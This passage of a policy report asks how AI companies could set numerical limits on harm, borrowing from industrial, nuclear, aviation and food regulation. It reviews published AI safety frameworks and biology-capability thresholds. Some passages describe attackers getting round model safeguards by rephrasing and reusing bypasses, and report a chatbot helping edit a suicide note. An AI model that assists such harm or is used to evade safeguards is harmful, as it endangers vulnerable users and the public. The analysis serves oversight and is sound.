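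The sample standard therefore needs a second limit, on false alarms. For example, it could allow the chatbot to treat at most 5 percent of the 950,000 users who are not in crisis as if they were. That would be up to 47,500 people a month, or roughly one false alarm for every crisis it handles correctly. The limit on false alarms can be much looser than the limit on misses, because giving someone a hotline number they don't need is far less harmful than missing a crisis, which can end in death. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

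The clinicians should also judge whether the chatbot's help was suitable, because a hotline number followed by a refusal may leave a person feeling rejected. This makes the measurement more subjective, and Altman has said that experts are still unsure how best to handle these conversations, according to Giacomazzo in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. A rigid definition could lock in a response that later research finds harmful, so the outside panel should review the definition regularly.

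### When people dispute the cause

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later found that ChatGPT had helped edit her daughter's suicide note.

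Koessler and colleagues suggest borrowing a legal test of whether the harm would have occurred "but for the model". In a case like this, it may be impossible to know. Even if ChatGPT did not cause her illness, a different response might have led her to seek help, or might have changed nothing. Families have brought similar disputes to court, and a California court has combined cases involving ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment while the facts emerge.

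The sample standard counts missed crises rather than deaths that the chatbot caused, because the company could contest every such death and auditors might wait years for a verdict. To identify a missed crisis, an auditor can read the conversation and judge whether the chatbot directed the user to suitable help. The auditor doesn't have to decide what would have happened otherwise, which is also why the standard has no baseline.

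Under this definition, the company could meet its limit even if its chatbot contributed to deaths in ways the definition does not cover, such as by helping with a suicide note after offering a hotline. The company should therefore also send every death or serious injury it learns of to outside reviewers, whether or not it accepts any responsibility. These cases would not count towards the 1 percent, but the reviewers could recommend changes to the definition of a missed crisis. They would need access to the conversations. Reiley has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died.

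## How do other industries decide how much harm is acceptable?

The 1 percent limit on missed crises is invented, and a company that adopted it would have to justify the number. Regulators of factories, reactors, aircraft and food have had to set real limits, usually starting from risks that people already accept or from what an industry can achieve at reasonable cost. The table gives limits from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety, and from three US regulators: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

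| Regulator | Limit | What follows above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The company has to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost or stop the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| NRC | For people near a reactor, 0.1 percent of their risk of death from other accidents, and 0.1 percent of their risk of death from cancer | No automatic penalty; the goals influence whether the NRC requires safety improvements |
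| FAA | A chance of 1 in a billion per flight hour for each fault that could kill two or more people | Before certification, the manufacturer has to change the design or find another way to show that the fault is extremely improbable |
| FDA | For peanut butter, an average below 30 insect fragments per 100 grams | The FDA regards the food as "adulterated" and can take enforcement action |

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

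HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands. HSE considers risks above the limits in the table unacceptable, whatever the benefits. It considers risks below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" and does not usually require further action unless a practicable improvement is available. It tolerates risks between these levels if the company keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

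HSE justified the lower boundary by comparing it with the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime, and with the risks of everyday activities such as using electricity. It based the upper limits on the activities hardest to control and on international agreements. The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers because other people impose the risk on the public.

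The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, 1 in 21,438 British construction workers died at work, so construction could have become about 20 times as dangerous before it reached the limit for workers. ALARP is therefore the main constraint on companies. It requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that dates from the 1949 court case Edwards v National Coal Board.

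HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, explained how inspectors should apply the test at chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Suppose a new valve costs £3 million and would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths over the life of a plant. The benefit is £825,000, so the valve costs 3.6 times as much as it is worth. The guidance mentioned a suggested ceiling of 10 times the benefit for the most serious tolerable risks, and assumed that the multiple should fall towards 1 as the risk falls. The company would probably have to fit the valve if the risk were near the upper limit, but not if it were near the lower one.

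To show compliance, a company starts with recognised good practice. The largest chemical sites also submit a safety report, in which the company can explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not. Inspectors judge the explanation. HSE describes its numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

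### Plotting frequency against deaths

A limit on each person's risk does not account for how many people a single accident could kill. HSE therefore also sets a limit for major industrial sites of a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. It based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that danger just tolerable after improvements.

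Safety engineers show such limits on an F-N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's withdrawn guidance extended the 50-death limit to accidents of other sizes by assuming a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. Frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same everywhere on the line:

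F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the limit is therefore 1 in 10,000 a year.

Suppose engineers expect that, over 100,000 years, a plant would have 50 accidents that kill 10 people each, 5 that kill 50 each and 8 that kill 200 each.

| Deaths (N) | Expected accidents killing N or more, per 100,000 years | Limit per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 100 |
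| 50 | 13 | 20 |
| 200 | 8 | 5 |

The plant meets the limit for 50 deaths but exceeds the limit for 200. Its owner could lower the risk by storing less of the chemical that could cause the largest accident.

The slope of the line reflects a moral choice. A steeper line would treat one accident that kills 200 people as worse than 200 accidents that each kill one. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a similar weighting, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, 100 deaths in one accident count as about 250. HSE's guidance later noted that research had questioned such weightings. When a risk was too high only by the societal measure, HSE asked companies to make affordable improvements voluntarily but did not force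 them to reduce the risk.

### Nuclear risk as a fraction of other risks

In 1954 the US Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents but did not define it. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor until 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an advisory committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider numerical safety goals. The commission adopted its final policy on safety goals in 1986.

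The nuclear safety goal for sudden deaths covers an average person living within a mile of the site boundary (Kadak, 2008, *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making*). If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, a reactor should add no more than a 1 in 2 million annual risk of death. Because the limit depends on the risk from other accidents, a doubling of road deaths would raise the permitted nuclear risk even though reactors would be no safer.

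The advisory committee's early proposals also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. The committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

Engineers compare a reactor with the goals by estimating the probability of each chain of failures that could release radiation, then the number of deaths that would follow. The committee also proposed limits on events earlier in the chain, including a goal that large-scale melting of the fuel happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency, because of sabotage, earthquakes and other complications, so it proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt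 would lead to a large release. Capability thresholds for AI similarly limit something that comes before the harm and is easier to assess than the harm itself.

The policy "was not a regulation", so a reactor that misses a goal has not broken a rule. Radiation doses have separate, binding limits, and for 50 years operators have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping this duty, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The NRC would keep the dose limits and require stronger precautions as workers' doses approach them. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity. The proposal was still pending in late August, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*.

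The NRC says its dose limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. But the figures for British construction show that a limit can be far above the actual risk. Without a duty to keep reducing the risk, a company has less reason to stay far below the limit.

### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation number comes from the design of Concorde in the 1960s. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how British regulators derived it:

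- They put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours.
- They roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or 1 per 10 million hours.
- They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the risk equally among them, which gave 1 in a billion for each.

The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under this approach have had an acceptable safety record. It allows less serious faults to happen more often. For example, the limit is 1 in 10 million per flight hour for a fault that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers.

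No manufacturer could fly enough to prove a failure rate of 1 in a billion hours. By the rule of three, it would need about 3 billion hours without the fault, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. Suppose either of two systems can keep an aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire, both will fail at least once in 100 million hours on average, which is ten times the limit.

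The FAA therefore does not accept the calculation alone. Manufacturers also have to look for shared causes of failure and show that no single failure would be catastrophic. A low calculated probability is not enough if experience indicates that the fault can happen. These safeguards were in place when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes.

The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for evacuation equipment, rather than a probability estimate, because so many things can lead to an emergency evacuation that nobody can calculate how likely one is. For complex software, it also relies on checks of how engineers specified, built and tested the system.

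### Insect fragments in peanut butter

The FDA's *Food Defect Levels Handbook* sets limits for natural, unavoidable food defects that are not a health hazard. The FDA allows these defects because growing and processing food without them would be economically impractical. Laboratories check compliance by counting defects in samples, using specified methods. The FDA uses the results "in deciding whether to recommend regulatory action", so exceeding a limit does not automatically lead to a penalty.

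Under FDA rules, a producer also cannot mix a contaminated batch with a clean one to bring down the average, because the mixture is unlawful whatever its final count. The FDA can take enforcement action against food below the limit if the food is harmful or was poorly manufactured. The sample standard for missed crises sets a separate limit for each age group, which similarly prevents good results in one group from offsetting bad results in another.

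### What carries over to AI

ALARP would fill a gap in the sample standard for missed crises. If the chatbot misses 400 of the 50,000 people in crisis each month, the company is within its limit and has no duty to improve. A second filter might halve the misses. If one missed crisis in 1,000 leads to a death that timely help would have prevented, the filter would save 2.4 lives a year, worth about £4 million at HSE's 2008 value. Under ALARP, the company would have to install the filter if it cost that much, and perhaps even if it cost several times more. But if only one missed crisis in 10,000 leads to such a death, the benefit falls to about £400,000. Nobody knows the real rate, so the company and its auditor could disagree about whether ALARP requires the filter.

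Estimates for catastrophes are even less certain. Aircraft engineers can use failure records for individual components, but AI developers have no comparable records for the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. AI systems also change more often than aircraft. The FAA expects a manufacturer to reconsider its safety analysis whenever it modifies a certified aircraft. Under the same rule, an AI company that updates its model every month would have to reconsider its analysis each time, which is feasible for automated tests but difficult for a long argument about the risk of a biological attack.

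A general-purpose model also has no unit of use as natural as the flight hour. If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year, a fault that occurs once per billion flight hours will happen about once a century. If each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users had one conversation a week, one catastrophe per billion conversations would mean about one a week. A company could set a limit per year instead, but it would have to add up the risks from coding, medical advice, companionship and every other use.

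Attackers make these calculations even less reliable. A worn valve fails by chance, but a person who finds a way around a model's safeguards can reuse it and share it. The same method may also defeat several safeguards. Multiplying their individual failure rates, as if they were independent parts of an aircraft, would then greatly understate the risk.

HSE's stricter limit for people who did not choose a risk applies better to AI. Someone who dies in an attack planned with AI may never have used it, so a company could reasonably set a lower limit for harm to people who don't use its AI than for harm to informed adult users. HSE also recognises that the public may want more protection than the average risk suggests. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres, although the risk of death had been low. The public may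 similarly support extra protection for teenagers who use chatbots.

### Should AI companies borrow the numbers?

Koessler and colleagues argue that limits on risk would make AI companies more likely to act on their risk estimates. Such limits would also leave companies free to replace a safeguard when a better one appears, while a rule that names particular safeguards could lock in poor ones. They cite US nuclear regulation as a precedent for using limits on risk to choose safety measures. The NRC's advisory committee made a similar case in 1979. It accepted that engineers would often have to rely on judgment, but thought numerical goals would give them a useful yardstick.

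The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, gives reasons to distrust calculated accident risks. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee, have the same design and operator. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but after recalculation the difference fell to twofold. If a limit had been set between the old and new estimates, the same plant could have failed before the recalculation and passed after it. The group also says that a backup shutdown system has proved much less reliable than stated in risk assessments.

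The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise Britain's limits too, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Neither they nor the Union of Concerned Scientists were writing about AI, but false precision is a greater danger there because estimates of AI risk rest on much weaker evidence than estimates for reactors.

HSE warns against using its societal limit too widely. It says the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit floods from a burst dam or crushes in a stadium. An earlier British guide to nuclear risk, available from the nuclear regulator ONR, says different industries may need different limits, but all of them need to be clear about their risks and the limits on those risks.

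Extending HSE's line to an AI catastrophe that kills a million people would give a limit of 1 in 100 million a year. That limit would mean little, because no company could show that its models met it, and ten companies that each just met it would together create ten times the risk. It would also rest on a judgment about a few industrial sites on the Thames, so it would be less rigorous than it looked.

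AI companies should therefore adopt other industries' methods without copying their numerical limits. For harms they can count, such as missed crises, they can combine a firm limit with a duty to keep improving. For catastrophes, the FAA's rule against single failures is more useful than its 1-in-a-billion limit. An AI company could promise that no single safeguard failure would let a user obtain dangerous help with a biological weapon. An auditor could test this by switching off one safeguard at a time and attacking the rest, without estimating how often anyone will seek such help.

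## What limits have AI companies published?

The limits AI companies have published are mostly on what their models can do, and mostly concern catastrophes. Companies usually state these limits in words, such as the ability to replace a world-leading weapons expert, and decide for themselves whether a model has reached them. The limits appear in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework by then. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

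### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to apply their limits to powerful new models in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
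|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; very rapid automation of research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Highest biology limit | The model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon | The model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without people |
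| Kind of limit | Capability; for sabotage, also how much people rely on the model | Capability |
| Numbers | None for biology; for AI research, a doubled rate of progress, or replacing all research staff at no more than five times the cost | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; no maximum probability |
| Promised action | Extend existing protections to more uses, and publish an analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development as well at the "Critical" level |
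| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Outside review | Compulsory only in narrow circumstances; a yearly outside check that the company followed its procedures | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |

Anthropic has to get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's leaders, its board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can decide whether a report meets the second condition. The trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic says that none of its models has crossed the research threshold, so METR's reviews of its reports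 have gone further than the policy required.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Google DeepMind also used capability thresholds in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and added one for harmful manipulation. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise would not cover a model that offers the same help as a competitor's.

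xAI set pass marks in the August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework*. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on a published honesty test. An auditor could check both numbers, but neither is a demanding limit on harm. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting an answer.

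### How the promises have changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy did not give a number for "acceptable", but the commitment applied whatever other companies did.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model could help design new biological weapons make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to succeed. Anthropic aims to meet such standards but does not guarantee it will.

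Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to compromise on safety would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

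OpenAI had earlier made its safeguards partly conditional on those of other developers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Like Koessler and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons between developers could weaken every company's standards.

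Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's change was a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

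A promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives the public false comfort. But the old promise gave employees and outsiders something definite to hold Anthropic to, and the new one leaves much more to the company's judgment. In exchange, the public gets a risk report every three to six months, which at least makes that judgment easier to criticise.

Some of the smaller changes show how a company can respond to a breach by relaxing the limit. Anthropic's first policy required a full set of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). Its argument that the old schedule had forced staff to rush is plausible, and the three-day delay probably did little harm. But outsiders could see the breach only because the policy stated the limit as a number of months.

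OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's categories of harm in 2025. In the first version, a model reached the Critical threshold for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and finds it unconvincing. A year later, OpenAI included a related danger, harmful manipulation, in the document it wrote for regulators.

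Anthropic says its threshold for automated research has "proven difficult to operationalize", and has revised it twice since the February rewrite. Since July, the threshold has required progress at double the rate seen or expected without significant help from AI, even if AI is doing much of the work. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools keep it steady, then AI has doubled the pace but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. The revision also makes the threshold harder to reach. A few months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

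### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

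Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

The companies could improve least by copying one another in the area that covers limits. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state a risk tolerance, meaning the maximum probability and severity of harm it would accept. The company would then choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard its safeguards must meet when that sign appears. For example, if a model scored above a certain level on a virology test, its filters would have to stop a certain percentage of attempts to bypass them. The best practices of all twelve companies combined scored only 28 percent in this area, compared with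 75 percent for governance. Companies often defined their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions.

Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on giving internal auditors a role. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive responsible for risk.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limitations. The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, and provide little evidence of its quality or whether the company keeps it. The scoring also involves judgment. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and a company that manages risk well in another way could score badly. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite, which removed a firm promise but added risk reports. The finding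 about risk tolerances is the most secure, because readers can look for the missing numbers themselves.

### Scoring what companies did

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight commitments negotiated by the Biden administration, on matters such as testing, security and research into social harms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the companies had acted on them. The commitments were too vague to check directly, so the paper turned 30 phrases from them into yes-or-no questions. A company received a point for each yes supported by public evidence from the company itself.

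The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and some had good reason to keep security measures secret. A few largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The study also stops at the end of 2024.

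A full score can also mean little. One of the 30 questions was whether the company takes steps to protect children. A chatbot company could earn that point by adding a parental control, even if its product still harmed many children. The study is therefore a useful measure of how much companies have publicly done, but not of whether they did enough. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

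### Did Claude Mythos 5.2 cross the line?

In November 2026 Anthropic released a model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2, its higher biology threshold.

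A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. To cross CB-2, it must let a well-funded team develop a new weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic compares this with what the same team could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

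This describes a danger precisely, but it is hard to test because nobody can ethically ask a team to build the weapon. Anthropic therefore relies on substitutes, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, describes several.

- Specialists planned attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given any model a 4.
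- Biologists worked with experts in using AI to defend a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.
- In automated tests of virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These tests concern the lower threshold.

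The crop exercise is some evidence that the model can replace expertise, although the specialists in it were not world leaders in their field. Against this, Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2.

The results for Mythos 5.2 were somewhat higher. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its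 ideas were. Anthropic again decided the model had not crossed CB-2.

Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. Without that number, an auditor could verify the 15 days and the 3 out of 10 and still not be able to tell whether Anthropic applied its limit correctly. Anthropic could have announced beforehand, for example, that it would treat a feasibility score of 6 as crossing the limit unless outside experts agreed otherwise.

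Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. The version Anthropic introduced in March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of moderately resourced states. By June 2026, the test was whether a model could substitute for scarce experts. That month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might well have met the 2025 threshold.

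The decision about CB-2 may have changed little in practice. Anthropic had already applied expanded biology safeguards to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, although it judged none of them had crossed the threshold. If a model does cross CB-2, Anthropic's policy is mainly to extend existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting attacks. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* therefore proposes adding warning levels below the threshold, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. This would give outsiders a rule for decisions Anthropic now makes case by case.

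### What a controlled trial involves

When 13 of 16 people say they needed the model, they are guessing what they would have done without it. A randomised trial can measure this directly by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

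That is better evidence about novices than any written test, because a novice may still contaminate the sample after a model explains the procedure perfectly. But a trial of this size can miss a large effect when few people succeed. If 5 percent of novices completed the tasks without AI and 10 percent with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss the difference about four times in five.

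The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, because it tested novices and CB-2 concerns well-funded teams with trained scientists. A direct test would need to compare teams that have the model with teams that have a world-leading specialist, and there may be only a few hundred such specialists. The models Hong and colleagues tested were also more than a year old when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released three major models between the start of September and mid-November 2026, so a trial lasting several months is too slow to inform each release. It could still show how well the quicker tests predict what people achieve in a laboratory.

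### Why companies prefer words to numbers

Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which protections will be enough. Its most accurate tests change often, and a fixed test could miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. It has also found a fixed list of safeguards too rigid for future models, and prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low.

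Stelling and colleagues reply that outsiders cannot predict what a company will do under such a policy or tell afterwards whether it followed the policy. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for major decisions such as pausing development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes OpenAI for not stating how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic concedes part of this, noting that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

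The companies are right that a precise probability of catastrophe would be mostly guesswork, but they could still put numbers on the evidence they already collect. For example, a company could set a pass mark for each test in advance. xAI's pass marks are too lenient, but any reader can see that because xAI states them as numbers.

Companies should also say what they will do when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic likewise treats its models as having crossed CB-1 because it cannot be sure they have not. It was also uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, but concluded that it had not. Requiring companies to assume a model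 has crossed a threshold unless they can show otherwise would often settle close cases without a numerical estimate of risk.

### Everyday harms without a limit

Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company says it addresses other risks through its usage rules and research on social effects. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that OpenAI defines as severe. Neither document sets a maximum for missed suicide crises, bad advice on eating disorders, emotional dependence, sexual exploitation of children, discrimination, fraud or invented facts. OpenAI's one-hour target for alerting parents is a partial exception.

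The companies do measure some of these harms. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes tests on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety, political bias and elections. But a worse result does not breach any published limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model, when tested as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the public version may behave better. Even so, no published minimum refusal rate required the company to fix the problem or explain why the rate was acceptable.

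The companies cannot say that the science is too immature for numbers on these harms, because they already calculate the numbers before each release. Anthropic could publish a minimum score for its suicide and self-harm tests before it tests its next model. That would not be a limit on missed crises in real use, but an auditor could check it immediately.

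## Does publishing a limit reduce harm or excuse it?

A published limit can reduce harm if outsiders measure the results and the company faces consequences for exceeding the limit. Otherwise, it may mainly help the company defend harm below the limit. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Some American water utilities broke fewer rules once they had to report violations to their customers, but many heart surgeons became less willing to operate on the sickest patients once their patients' death rates were public.

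The case for publishing a limit is that a company finds it harder to bend a limit it set in advance, outsiders can compare companies, and breaches become visible. To conclude that harm will fall, one also has to assume that customers, regulators or courts will respond to breaches.

### Are the premises true?

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) criticised the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk because a company could comply by documenting a serious risk and deciding that the risk was acceptable to the company, whatever it meant for others. The institute wanted companies to set red lines before each assessment, so that they could not move the lines once profits were at stake.

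A company can still produce a low estimate under a fixed limit, and Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator might have to make its own estimate to check. The first premise is therefore much stronger for missed crises, which an outsider can count, than for the chance of a biological attack.

Comparing companies is harder than it looks, even when they use the same definitions. Suppose two chatbots each meet 1,000 people in crisis.

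| | People who state the danger openly | People who only hint | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | Misses 5 of 500 (1%) | Misses 25 of 500 (5%) | 30 (3%) |
| Chatbot B | Misses 18 of 900 (2%) | Misses 6 of 100 (6%) | 24 (2.4%) |

Chatbot A does better with both kinds of user but worse overall, because more of its users hint. Companies would have to publish the two rates separately, or let an auditor run the same conversations on both products.

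The third premise holds if someone outside the company can take the measurement. Outside testers could check whether OpenAI meets its one-hour target for alerting parents, but they could not count missed crises in real use because they cannot see the conversations.

### Water utilities and heart surgeons

In 1996 the US Congress required water utilities to give customers a yearly report listing any violations of drinking-water rules. Large utilities had to mail it to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared violations at 517 Massachusetts utilities before and after the change. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations at the larger utilities by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

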